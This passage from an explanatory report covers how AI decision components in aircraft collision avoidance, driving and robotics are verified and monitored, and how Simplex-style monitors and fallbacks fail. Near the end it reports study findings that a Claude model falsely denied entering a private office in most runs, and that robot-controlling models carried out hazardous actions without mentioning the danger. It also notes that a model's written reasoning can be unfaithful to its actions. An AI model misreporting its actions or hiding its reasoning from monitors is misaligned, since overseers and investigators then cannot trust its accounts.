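Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "sanity checks". To show that aircraft stay apart, a proof has to cover a series of decisions and how the aircraft respond to each, as a closed-loop test does. Their method, known as reachability analysis, works roughly as follows:

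1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells.
2. Use a verifier to find every piece of advice that the network might give in each cell.
3. Work out every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next second, allowing for a range of turn rates or accelerations.
4. Repeat, and check whether any reachable cell contains a near mid-air collision.

The method includes every cell the system could reach, and may include some it cannot. If none of these cells contains a collision, the system is safe under the stated assumptions. A collision in one of them does not prove the system unsafe, because the real system may never reach that cell.

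Julian and Kochenderfer applied it to two simplified systems inspired by ACAS X, one giving vertical advice and one horizontal. They proved both safe as long as the aircraft stayed within certain limits on acceleration and turning, and they could include pilot delay and sensor error. In the horizontal system, both aircraft flew at fixed speeds. Once they allowed sharp enough manoeuvres, they could no longer guarantee safety. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that under this kind of analysis, one very unlikely series of accelerations is enough for a system to count as unsafe, so it calculates probabilistic guarantees instead.

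Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 networks themselves and allowed the speeds to vary. They made the task easy for the system by assuming that the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed all advice exactly and immediately.

They worked backwards from collisions, dividing every possible near mid-air collision into 1,267,200 groups and calculating where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They kept only the positions from which the network would have given the necessary advice, then went back another second. If these steps led back to an intruder outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, they had found an encounter the system would fail to resolve. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, headings and speeds before passing them to the network. This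 left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the network on each one. They then replayed any collision they found on the original networks without rounding.

The search usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder coming from behind, and the system turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the range for that network input.

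Random simulation did much worse at finding such cases. Among encounters where the aircraft were losing vertical separation, 150 million simulations produced only about seven collisions, all with the system's own aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or less. The backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also proved that the system avoids collisions when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounded inputs. The proof checks for collisions once a second, so two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,000 feet per second could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time, which a safety claim for a real aircraft would need.

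### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each test consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tests in the main track. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tests within the limit of 116 seconds per test, although some of these tests had originally taken days.

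| Type of network | Largest network (parameters) | Tests | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety conditions for controllers | 4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

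The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its operations and the chosen tests as well as its size. The tools solved tests on VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but struggled with transformers less than a thousandth of its size, which contain operations that are harder to bound. Some VGGNet16 tests allow changes to only a single pixel, while the transformer tests exclude any that a simple method could already solve. For traffic signs, every solved test produced a counterexample, so no tool proved that any of these networks would keep recognising a sign under the permitted changes to the image.

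The controller tests come closest to a proof about a whole encounter. Each network combines a control policy with a model of the system it controls, and the verifier checks, among other things, whether a system that starts in a safe state will stay in one. But these systems have only two to six state variables, far fewer than it would take to describe traffic on a busy road.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or a counterexample that did not work. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check, so the competition accepts it unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Under this rule, one tool, ACT, received full marks for claiming to prove all 200 transformer properties. Those claims may be right, but the score does not establish this, since the winner could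 prove only 123 of the properties and ACT gave ten incorrect or invalid answers elsewhere.

Rounding is another source of error. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that separate software can check. This would also help assessors trust tools such as Vibecheck, which researchers created in two months with an AI coding assistant. It came second and gave no incorrect answers in the main track.

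### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property the engineer wrote down, so it cannot correct a bad requirement such as Uber's one-second braking delay. It also applies only to the network the verifier analysed, so developers have to repeat it if they retrain or convert the network.

The input region causes the most difficulty. An ACAS Xu proof starts from the reported distance and direction of the intruder, so it does not cover a mistaken belief state. Julian and Kochenderfer's method can allow for sensor errors up to a stated size, but it does not cover an intruder that the sensors miss completely.

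For cameras, even describing the right region is hard. The transformer tests let each colour value in an image change by at most 1/255 of its range. Fog or a low sun changes an image far more, and in a different way. One alternative is to train a second network to generate images from a few inputs. In one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, the generator takes a distance and four numbers representing the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier checks both networks together to show that the estimated distance stays close to the distance given to the generator. The top two tools solved 20 of these 21 tests. Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so an assessor also needs evidence that these images resemble real camera images.

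Despite these limits, proof can rule out a whole class of failure. Katz and colleagues proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left within a stated region. Testers then do not need to search that region for wrong advice and can concentrate on the sensors and the aircraft's response. An unsuccessful attempt at proof can be just as useful. Bak and Tran found collisions that are harder to dismiss because their favourable assumptions ruled out a slow pilot or a faulty sensor as the cause.

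### Checking a network against its original table

The hybrid design described earlier, called a Safety Net, stores the correct advice for every input that a collision-avoidance network gets wrong. During flight, the system first checks the stored entries for the current situation and runs the network only if there is no match. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that this makes a simplified horizontal system almost 1,000 times smaller than its original table, and a simplified vertical system more than 10 times smaller. The tables for the full ACAS X systems are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones, so the savings may not carry over.

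Checking every point on the table's grid leaves the gaps between the points unchecked. An earlier version of the design divided the inputs into boxes and used verifiers to check each whole box. If the verifiers could not confirm that the network agreed with the table throughout a box, the system stored the table's advice for that box. This covers the gaps, but the researchers applied it only to aircraft at fixed speeds that had already lost vertical separation. Even this limited case required 304,000 boxes.

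*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes a simpler way to deal with the gaps by rounding each input to a fixed grid that includes the table's own points. The network then never receives an input between grid points, and developers can check it by running it on every grid point. However, rounding makes the advice less precise. Julian and Kochenderfer's horizontal table has 41 values for the intruder's direction. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, so rounding to them could shift the direction by up to 4.5°. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of nearly 800 feet, more than the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. Their original table has the same weakness because it uses the nearest entry.

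A hybrid that matches its table perfectly reproduces any mistakes in the table. In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the system advised a turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get clear. They suggest extending the system's range so it can advise a turn sooner. Storing more entries from a table with the same range would not have prevented that collision.

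## Monitors and fallbacks that act when a decision is unsafe

Training records, tests and proofs all leave some chance that a decision component will choose a dangerous action in service. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, which checks the component during operation, and a fallback, which takes over when the monitor finds a problem. An assessor then has to judge the monitor and the fallback as well as the component.

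### The Simplex arrangement

Many of these systems follow a design called Simplex. It has an unverified decision component, a simpler controller that engineers trust, a monitor, and a rule for switching between the component and the controller. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The trusted controller doesn't have to do everything the decision component does, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. In a driverless car, it might only be able to brake in its lane.

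Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a version that repeats these steps in every control cycle:

1. The decision component proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the trusted controller could keep the system safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the trusted controller acts instead.

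A system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because the monitor allows only actions that lead to another recoverable state. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over while recovery is still possible. This holds however the component chose its action, which makes the design attractive for learned policies. But it assumes that the monitor has the right information about the current state and predicts the next one correctly.

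Step 3 is stricter than checking that nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid it. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers another 10 metres, so the switch must begin at least 35 metres away. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the switch must begin at least 60 metres away, so a monitor set for a dry road would switch 25 metres too late.

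For complicated systems, engineers often cannot work out all the recoverable states in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback during operation and check that it ends in a safe state, although predictions further ahead are less reliable.

### Checking the proposed action

The simplest check is a rule, such as one that stops an air traffic agent from sending an aircraft to an altitude that a nearby aircraft already occupies. The safe-distance rule for cars can serve the same purpose. In reinforcement learning, researchers often use "shield" to mean a filter that blocks unsafe actions during training. A policy trained with a shield may have little experience of the situations the shield prevented, so an assessor needs to know whether the shield will stay in place after training.

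A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. It is a quantity *h* that is positive when the system has safety margin left and zero at the limit. For the car approaching an obstacle,

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* is the speed and *b* is the hardest available braking. This is the distance left over after an emergency stop. The filter permits an action only if

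d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ 0

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero.

If the car brakes at a rate *c*, then *h* changes at the rate −*v* + *vc*/*b*. Putting this into the inequality gives the least braking that the filter will accept:

*c* ≥ *b*(1 − α*h*/*v*)

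With *v* = 20 m/s, *b* = 8 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the results are as follows.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | None |
| 45 m | 20 m | 4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 m/s² |

The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If the component proposes braking at 1 m/s² from 45 metres away, the filter raises this to 4 m/s², but it would leave a proposal of 5 m/s² unchanged. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. This calculation ignores response time, which a real filter would have to include.

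Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier filters avoid the abrupt changes of a Simplex switch but usually need more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists rapid back-and-forth changes as a problem of barrier filters too, and treats Simplex as the better choice where computing power and time are short. Barrier filters also need a suitable *h*, which is easy to find for one car and one wall but very difficult for a busy junction.

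### Checking the inputs and the component's uncertainty

A check on the action does not help if the system has failed to detect an obstacle, because the calculated margin will be large. Engineers therefore also check whether the component is in a situation it can handle.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic sign detector for European cars to distinguish several kinds of unfamiliar input. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training images. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign that the images covered well. A monitor that checks only the country and the weather would let the rare sign through. A monitor that compares each image with the training data might detect the rare sign, but would probably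 miss the sign that the detector never learned, because the image would resemble the training data.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned. These detectors therefore need much of the same evidence as the component they check.

A third kind of check uses the component's own uncertainty. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose a confidence score for the obstacle detector in a self-parking car. The score combines uncertainty about the model and its data with current measurements of conditions such as fog and light. It estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

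Fenn and colleagues warn that a network can be wrong and still report high confidence, particularly on inputs unlike its training data. They also discuss designs that replace an uncertain estimate with a worst-case value. For example, if the network's estimate of road grip is uncertain, the monitor could use the value for a wet road and switch at 60 metres instead of 35. This works only when engineers can establish the worst case independently.

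### How much risk remains

Suppose a component issues an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of them. If every missed command causes harm, the rate is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per hour, or once in 100,000 hours.

Needless switches add to this. If the monitor switches to the fallback without good reason once in 10 hours, and each switch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, they contribute

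0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 per hour,

which is as much again. The total is one harmful event in 50,000 hours. Making the monitor more sensitive could make matters worse. If it halved the missed commands but doubled the needless switches, the total would rise to one in 40,000 hours.

The fallback can also fail when the switch is justified. Real emergencies are harder to handle than false alarms, so the chance of harm per switch might be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The commands that the monitor catches would then add another 0.00001 harmful events per hour.

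Measured error rates can be far worse than 1%. In the robot tests described earlier, from *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, RoboBrain2.5 raised no false alarms but missed 98.4% of failures. Monitoring the same component, it would reduce harm only from once in 1,000 hours to once in 1,016. RoboBrain2.0-32B missed 14.4% of failures and raised false alarms in 64.4% of safe situations. If it made one check a minute, it would cause about 39 needless switches an hour. If each switch again had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the system would cause harm about once in 250 hours, four times as often as with no monitor.

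### A system in service: Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The "unverified component" is the pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness. The monitor repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system levels the wings and pulls up at 5g.

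Its designers ranked the requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To decide when an activation would be too early, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to. The researchers concluded that an activation was not a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover.

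According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. This implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 550 recoveries would fail in similar conditions. Hobbs and colleagues also cite a reliability of 98%. If this were the chance of a successful recovery, about 33 of the 1,670 would have failed, so the two figures probably measure different things.

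In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it. By May 2020, the system had saved 10 pilots and nine F-16s, according to its developer, Lockheed Martin, quoted in Defence Blog. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is also preparing to install it.

These rescues show that Auto GCAS works in real emergencies, but calculating its detection rate would also require a count of the emergencies it missed. Its task is also easier than that of a monitor for a driverless car, because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and one manoeuvre is enough to avoid it.

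### When monitor and component fail together

The 1% miss rate is useful only if it applies to the component's actual mistakes. Suppose that 10% of unsafe commands occur because low sun dazzles a camera, and the monitor relies on the same camera. The monitor misses all of these commands as well as 1% of the rest, or 10.9% of unsafe commands. Harm from missed commands rises from once in 100,000 hours to about once in 9,200. Even if the shared camera caused only 1% of unsafe commands, harm from missed commands would nearly double.

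Separate sensors do not prevent every shared failure. A monitor at Tempe with its own cameras might still have failed if its designers had also assumed that people cross only at crosswalks. Two networks trained on the same recordings can have the same gaps. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, notes that in nuclear plants the main concern about common-cause failures is software faults that appear in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or types of sensor for learned components.

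The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) relies on GPS and a terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Both still work if the pilot faints. But if a learned component planned the aircraft's route from the same database, and a hill were missing from it, the component could route the aircraft into the hill and Auto GCAS could fail to intervene.

Making a monitor independent of the main system has drawbacks. Fenn and colleagues describe a monitor with its own sensors, but cite critics who argue that these will be less capable than the main system's. Separate sensors can also interfere with each other, and Uber disabled the Volvo's emergency braking for this reason.

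Testers need to measure the monitor's miss rate on unsafe decisions that the component itself made, because faults they invent may be easier to detect. They can show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of these decisions if they test it on about 300 and it catches them all. If the component makes one unsafe decision per 1,000 hours, collecting 300 would take about 300,000 hours of operation, so in practice testers have to search for them in simulation.

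### When stopping is itself dangerous

A fallback should lead to a state that the system can safely stay in. For a slow delivery robot, that may mean stopping. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks that put an aeroplane into a safe circling path or a spacecraft into a safe orbit. A circling aeroplane is safe only until its fuel runs low, so the fallback also needs a way to land it.

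Stopping in a motorway lane exposes a car to traffic behind it. A driver travelling at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, that driver will hit the stationary car. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but the fallback then needs working sensors and must judge gaps in the traffic to change lanes, so it is no longer a simple controller. The car could instead store a safe path in every cycle and follow the latest one if its sensors fail, but other vehicles may have moved into that path.

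Stopping is not always safe in medical treatment either. If an insulin pump stops, the patient's blood sugar can rise dangerously, but if it keeps running, it can deliver too much insulin. The pump could fall back to a fixed dose set by a clinician and sound an alarm, but the right dose depends on the patient's current condition.

Fallbacks can also conflict. An aircraft that climbs to avoid the ground may enter airspace it must stay out of. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the more serious danger first and another that looks for a manoeuvre to avoid both dangers. The second can find better solutions but costs much more to develop.

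### Recognising the edge of the operating domain

A system should sometimes switch to a fallback because conditions have changed, even if the AI component has made no error. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow. As rain turns to sleet and then snow, the robot may be unable to detect when it has left its operating domain.

Systems often have to measure conditions indirectly. A car without a precise rain gauge can treat its wipers reaching their fastest setting as its limit, provided that this happens before the rain exceeds the level for which the developer claims safety. Limits also need a margin for slow or inaccurate sensors. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a drone able to fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might use a limit of 12 km/h. If the wind keeps crossing the limit, the drone could switch repeatedly in and out of normal flight, so it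 may be safer to make it wait before resuming.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use decision trees to refine such limits from simulations of the parking system. Two rules in their published example contradict each other. In otherwise identical conditions, one places every speed above about 44 km/h outside the domain, while the other places speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if rain is not too heavy. A monitor that used both rules would need a way to choose between them, and engineers would have to check the rules before relying on either.

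A system must respond safely outside the boundary as well as recognise it. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to plan for those conditions, because the usual fallback may not suit them. A drone that normally lands when it loses contact with its base should not land if the wind has blown it out to sea. Handing control to a person is another option, but only if that person has time to take over.

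### Does a good monitor make assurance of the component unnecessary?

In principle, the Simplex argument holds whatever the decision component does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can then change the component without verifying the safety mechanism again. This is an advantage for learned policies, which developers retrain often. But Hobbs and colleagues also say that a monitor is meant to increase confidence in safety and does not replace the need for some confidence in the component.

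To meet the target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour that Sifakis gives for safety-critical systems, a monitor for the component above could miss at most 1 in 100,000 unsafe commands. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to run the monitor on about 300,000 unsafe commands and find that it caught them all. If the component instead issued an unsafe command once in a million hours, the monitor could miss 1% of them and still meet the target.

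Aviation practice also only partly relaxes the requirements on a learned component that has a monitor and fallback. It grades development rigour from level A, the strictest, to level E. Fenn and colleagues explain that if the monitor and fallback have to meet level A, the learned component still has to meet at least level C. The monitor must also detect all of the component's failures under all operating conditions, and none of those failures may disable the monitor. They think separation could achieve the last condition, but doubt whether learned components can meet the other two.

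Relying on a monitor is easiest to justify when the danger is easy to define, the monitor has independent information and the fallback is dependable, as with Auto GCAS. In city traffic, the monitor has to solve much of the same perception problem as the component. Retraining the component can also change its mistakes. A monitor that caught 99% of the old version's unsafe commands may catch a smaller share of the new version's, so developers have to test the two together again.

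## Models that merge perception and decision

Decision Safety Analysis and much of the testing and proof that builds on it rely on separating what a system detects from what it decides. An end-to-end driving network removes that separation by turning camera images directly into a planned path or steering and braking commands. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) also take an instruction, and some write an explanation along with the action. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google made RT-2 by training a large language model that could process images to output robot actions directly. General-purpose language models can now control robots too, often by calling software tools that move an arm or a hand.

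### What an assessor can no longer inspect

If the shuttle at the roundabout enters and hits a cyclist, engineers with a modular system can check the log to see whether the world model contained the cyclist. In an end-to-end network, no designer has assigned any internal number to mean "cyclist to the right", so engineers can't easily tell whether the network missed the cyclist or made a bad choice. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash in such detail because Uber's software recorded every classification and predicted path.

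The decision is also hard to test separately from perception. If the planner is a separate component, a tester can give it a perfect description of the scene, such as a cyclist 10 metres away, and check what it chooses. With a merged model, the tester has to supply images of that cyclist, and a wrong action may be due to the lighting in the images.

The wording of an instruction can also change the result. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a robot test in which a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When testers added a hint about how to hold it, the robot lifted the pot with both hands. The wording of instructions therefore belongs in the operating domain, but people can phrase the same request in more ways than any test can include.

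### The safety case for SimLingo

SimLingo is a driving model that works from camera images, follows instructions and comments on the traffic. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for it in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*. They concentrated on unsafe requests from passengers, such as a request to reverse towards a pedestrian, a danger that older driving systems do not have.

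They began with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a method from the car industry that rates how severe and how likely each hazard is, and how well someone could control it. They listed five functions:

- process the camera information properly
- reach the destination
- comment on the driving situation
- "align the action space"
- reject dangerous instructions.

They then worked out what could happen if a function failed in each of nine situations: at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. They also extended HARA with "safe events", in which the car carries out a safe instruction.

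The top claim in the safety case is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. Two of the claims beneath it are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. For each of these two claims, Yu and colleagues wrote a reusable template that breaks it down by driving situation. In their procedure, the analyst searches the system's documentation for evidence to support each of the lowest-level claims. The published procedure gives no threshold for how often the model must reject a dangerous instruction, and no step for handling a claim that lacks adequate evidence.

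The stated context also limits the case. SimLingo runs in CARLA, a driving simulator where vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Even complete evidence would therefore support a claim only about CARLA. Real road users react to the car in ways that randomly behaving ones do not.

More fundamentally, the nine situations describe what the car is doing but not what is around it. "Vehicle reversing" covers both an empty car park and one with a child behind the car, where the same instruction needs opposite responses. Yu and colleagues conclude that instructions need explicit labels as safe or dangerous because their safety depends heavily on context. But on the road, SimLingo has to make that judgement from its own camera images. If it fails to detect the child, it will probably also fail to reject the instruction, so one missed detection can make the claims about both perception and rejection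 false.

The safe events have no risk ratings, so this part of the analysis would not measure the danger of refusing a good instruction, such as "stop" from a passenger who has noticed a cyclist. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile instructions, inconsistent perception, and the handling of uncertainty to future work.

### Is written reasoning evidence of why a model acted?

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) warns against inferring a VLA's missing belief state from its written reasoning, even if the model writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian and then slows. The paper calls reasoning functional if it improves the action and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, so good driving does not show that the explanation is true.

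In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning that four driving models write affects the paths they plan. They let a model write its reasoning, then either deleted the text or changed its decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had the model plan its path again from the same images. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning, then compared the remaining change in the path with the change from blanking the cameras. They also checked how often the path planned with the unedited text ended on the side the text had stated.

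The table below shows results for three of the models on one set of real driving events. The two middle columns give the change in the path as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

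AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but removing the text affected the path more than reversing its meaning did. An assessor could use such text to predict the direction of a manoeuvre, but not to establish its cause. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, the content of the text had some influence on the path, but the path went the stated way less than half the time. Part of that mismatch may come from how it was measured, because a bend in the road could outweigh a small nudge within the lane. In the fourth model, ORION, changing the decision in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

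A weak response to edited text is evidence that the text does not explain the model's driving, but it does not show that the model drives badly. One of the edits replaced a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear. If the pedestrian was still in the images, ignoring the false text was the safer response.

Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the object that a model had given as its reason, then reran the model. The new text never described the erased object as present, which suggests that the models' descriptions depend on the images. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the edited images, its text called for a nudge left, but the path stayed about the same.

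Foutter and colleagues instead inserted hazards, such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists, into 66 driving scenes and had another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge the responses. Alpamayo-1.5 responded properly to the hazard in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its path in 15.4%, but it did both, with the right reason in the text, in only 4.6%. Since none of the tested models had trained on AI-generated images, Foutter and colleagues treat the figures as a rough indication, not a measure of driving ability.

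Foutter and colleagues also trained a model, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies between the scene, the reasoning and the action, and used its scores as part of the reward for a driving model. On recorded driving in Germany, 61% of the driving model's responses were fully consistent, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but its average path error was about 4% higher. Its text and path both responded to the inserted hazards in 7.6% of cases. They describe this as 1.6 times Alpamayo-1.5's result, but with so few scenes the difference is about five cases against three. Gemini both produced the labels used to train Pinocchio and scored the final results, so some of the gain may come from matching how Gemini scores responses.

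Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency cannot prove faithfulness. A model can give an explanation that matches its action but compute the action in a different way. Training for consistency could make an assessor's job harder by removing obvious contradictions between text and action, which are useful warning signs.

A model's later account of its actions can also be unreliable. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), Claude models controlled a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had. Investigators therefore need independent records of where a robot went and what it did.

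### How capable these components are

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

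Robot performance is improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and counts the tasks on which the best system succeeds in at least 80% of attempts. The share of such tasks rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November. General-purpose language models now hold the first two places in its ranking, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots.

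Models made for robots have reached factories. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest VLA. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and sorted them into the order the line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model tracked the overall job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), but the report adds that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number or duration of the attempts.

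Success rates vary widely between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. An assessor can't assume that the 96% success rate from the factory test applies to another job, even for the same model.

### What a success rate leaves out

A robot that sorts 1,000 brackets with 96% success fails 40 times. Leaving a bracket in the container is much less serious than dropping it on someone's foot, but both count equally as failures in the success rate. Some of the 960 successes may also have involved harm, since a robot that knocks a worker's arm and then places the bracket correctly has completed its task. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, makes the same point about completion rates in general.

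Testers therefore need to count harm separately, over many attempts. If nobody is hurt in 1,000 attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that the injury rate is below about 3 per 1,000 attempts. At 1,000 brackets a day, there could still be about three injuries a day.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) measures harm in 91 hazardous household scenes, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. The simulator itself records whether harm occurred. The paper tests twelve language models that control the robot through tools, and eight VLAs. Ten of the twelve language models classified more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky when asked directly, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes when controlling the robot. Harm was most common when the hazard appeared only in the image and the instruction sounded harmless. In about half of the harmful episodes,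 the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim, so a monitor that read its text for signs of danger would have had little to detect.

The vision-language-action models almost never refused, but they caused little harm because they could rarely do the tasks. When the researchers trained them to do the tasks, harm increased. A weak model's low harm rate is therefore poor evidence that a more capable successor will also cause little harm.

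Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found that Claude models were nearly always harmless when they answered text questions about six everyday situations, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so this rate does not estimate how often such a failure would happen in homes. The results do show that an assessor cannot rely on a written safety test in place of testing the robot's actions.

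### Should the modules stay separate?

With separate modules, engineers can test each one, trace requirements to it and find out which one failed. They can also replace a faulty detector without retraining the planner. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists lack of interpretability among the main challenges for end-to-end driving, but also notes that end-to-end systems have fewer components.

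Supporters of merged models reply that separate modules discard information that matters for safety. At Tempe, for example, Uber's system discarded its record of the woman's earlier movements each time it reclassified her. A merged model could have used her posture, the bicycle and her steady movement across the road without classifying her. But it could also have learned from its training recordings that people rarely cross there, and nobody could have found that assumption by reading its design.

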